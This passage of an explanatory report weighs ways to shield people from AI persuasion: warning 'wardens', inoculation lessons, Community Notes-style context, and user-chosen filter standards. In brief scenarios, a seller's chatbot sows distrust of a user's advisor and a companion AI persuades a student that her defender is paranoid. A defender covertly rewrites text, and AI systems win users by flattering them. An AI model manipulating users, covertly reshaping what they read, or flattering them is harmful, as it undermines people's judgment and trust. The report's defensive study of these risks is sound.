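Users can still compromise after a mistaken warning. In one of Wachowiak and colleagues' tasks, an honest coding assistant had a good reason to ask for access to a folder. People who had a warden, the second AI that sends private warnings, were less willing to grant access, but they usually offered to upload particular files or paste in the text instead of refusing outright. If a filter had blocked the request, they couldn't have offered an alternative.

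### Training people in advance

Another approach, which psychologists call inoculation, is to show people weak examples of manipulative techniques before they face real manipulation. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a 2010 meta-analysis found that inoculation works in many settings and that resistance extends to arguments the training didn't cover. Researchers later ran 90-second videos about techniques such as scapegoating in YouTube's advertising slots, where about 5.4 million people saw them. Inoculation could help against attackers who keep changing their methods, but it has the same blind spots as a detector that works from a list of techniques.

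The evidence on AI is thinner. Aydin (2025), in *Think First, Verify Always*, gave 76 people a three-minute lesson on thinking for themselves before consulting an AI and checking important claims elsewhere. Another 75 had a lesson on passwords and software updates. On an 18-question test on AI threats, the first group scored 65.3% and the second 57.4%. But people took the test straight after the lesson, and nobody tried to manipulate them. The test measured how well their answers matched the principles the first group had just learned.

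*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had people play the part of a language model going through its own training. Participants showed signs of resisting potentially manipulative persuasion while viewing ethical recommendations from an AI more favourably. A defender should aim for both, since people who become more resistant to all persuasion also become more resistant to honest advice. It is unclear why the exercise helped. It improved people's reported knowledge of AI, but neither that knowledge nor their trust in AI predicted how they responded to persuasion.

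### Adding context

The largest test of added context is Community Notes on the social network X. Users write notes on misleading posts, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. X reported that in its own experiment, people who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or repost misinformation.

The effect on the whole network is less clear. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing the notes significantly reduced engagement with misleading posts, possibly because the notes come too late. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reports a median delay of more than 15 hours. During two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% of the most popular false claims in its sample received a visible note. Notes may still discourage the people who spread misinformation. The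 University of Rochester reports that people were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one with a note hidden from the public.

An AI advisor could remove most of the delay by attaching context as the user reads, as Tarsney's annotating systems would. But part of the delay comes from waiting for people with different views to agree that a note is fair. An AI that wrote notes in seconds would have to skip this step or predict how those people would vote. A prediction is probably good enough for the traffic finding. For the ethics talk, there may be no note about animals that both sides would accept, but the advisor could still offer a counterargument and say who makes it.

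### The defender's own influence

A defender that adds context or warnings also influences its user. A warning at the top of a message changes how she reads the rest of it. In Wachowiak and colleagues' investment task, the warden strengthened some participants' wish to avoid the worst outcome, although their stated goal was to maximise returns. In a business strategy task, people with an honest assistant were more likely to choose the better option if they also had a warden. The first effect was harmful and the second helpful, but in both cases the warden changed people's decisions when there was no manipulation to detect.

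Some designs give the defender even more influence. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that rewrites a text to remove its fallacies while keeping all the information. It is instructed to return only the new text, so a reader wouldn't know what it had changed. The detector that guided the rewriting was unreliable for some techniques. For example, several models were very bad at spotting red herrings. The work didn't test human readers, but a defender that rewrote the companion's arguments without telling the student would be influencing her covertly, which is one of the things it should protect her from.

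In one scenario in *Risks from AI persuasion*, technology companies automatically attach "context" to certain posts and improve it by measuring how well it changes readers' beliefs. Despite good intentions, the system ends up much like one trained for persuasion, with experts and authorities choosing the target beliefs. According to the essay, fact-checkers have already made mistakes of this kind, for instance by flagging posts that suggested Covid-19 had come from a laboratory.

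This is a danger for any defender whose developers judge it by how far it moves users back towards an approved answer. It would be safer to judge a note by whether it is accurate and whether people who disagree with its conclusion find it fair, as Community Notes tries to do.

Users may not notice if their defender is biased. Participants who had a warden rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 on average, despite its false alarms. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* found that people saw an automated fact-checker as less biased when the researchers described it as "97% accurate and industry leading" than when they said only that it was 97% accurate. Reputation can come from advertising as well as performance, so a company with a popular defender could gain a lot of unearned power over what its users believe.

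Manipulators can use warnings too. The supplement seller's chatbot could tell the man that drug companies have influenced his doctor and his AI advisor. If this warning worked like the political one in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, he would argue with the advisor's correction and learn less from it.

### Letting users choose the standard

Letting each user decide what a defender should do is one way to limit its power. The woman in the guilt-trip case might say beforehand that she doesn't want fundraisers to shame her. The defender could then hold back such messages without deciding whether shame is a fitting response to buying coffee. The smoker might ask to see frightening pictures because he knows that statistics don't move him. The student might want to hear any argument about animals, as long as her defender tells her when it suspects that someone chose the conclusion in advance.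 Users could also say how much they mind missing an honest message, which would change the threshold for blocking.

Asking users in advance gets their answer before the influence can distort it. But they can't foresee every kind of influence, and many never change a product's default settings, so the company that chooses the defaults would decide for them. The wording also matters, since more people would probably agree to "protection from emotional manipulation" than to "fewer appeals from charities", even if the two settings did the same thing.

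A manipulator could also try to get the user to weaken her defender's settings. The companion might, for example, convince the student that her defender was paranoid. A day's delay before weaker settings took effect would give her time to think, but if the defender really was paranoid, she would have to put up with it for another day.

Mistakes are easier to find when the defender shows its reasons. It can keep withheld messages in a folder, as spam filters do, and state which rule each one broke and the evidence for it. The voter can check a note like "This answer leaves out a traffic study, and here it is", but not a manipulation score of 0.83. Honest senders also need a way to appeal, because users rarely complain about messages they haven't read. A different defender or a person should hear the appeal, since the original defender would probably repeat its mistake. Attackers would also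 appeal, but a refundable deposit like the one Christiano proposed for messages could discourage them.

Competition between defenders would help people leave a bad one and keep a single company from setting the standard for everyone. A user could also ask two defenders with different standards about the same message and look into it herself if they disagreed. But competition favors the defenders that users like, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that people tend to prefer AI systems that flatter them to ones that push back. A defender could become popular by finding manipulation mainly in messages that its users already disliked.

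The most serious objection to user-chosen standards is that they can entrench existing beliefs. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a scenario in which people are so afraid of manipulation that they and their children see only material that fits their ideology. Groups with different beliefs could then become almost completely isolated from each other. The filters these users request would also slow moral progress, as Dai feared.

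The danger is smaller if users choose rules about methods rather than conclusions. A user who blocks false deadlines and undisclosed sponsors can still hear any opinion, unlike one who blocks arguments for the bypass. A defender might still apply a neutral rule unevenly. Its user or an outside auditor could check this by giving it pairs of messages that use the same technique for opposite conclusions. If it flagged 15% of the messages for the bypass and 5% of those against, it would be favoring one opinion.

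Some entrenchment would remain, just as some people now read only newspapers they agree with. Preventing it completely would require someone else to decide which arguments adults must hear, and that power would be easy to abuse. A milder safeguard is for the defender to apply the user's rules by adding warnings or context by default, and to block messages only when she specifically asks it to. She would still see arguments she disagreed with, and could notice if her defender kept flagging good ones.
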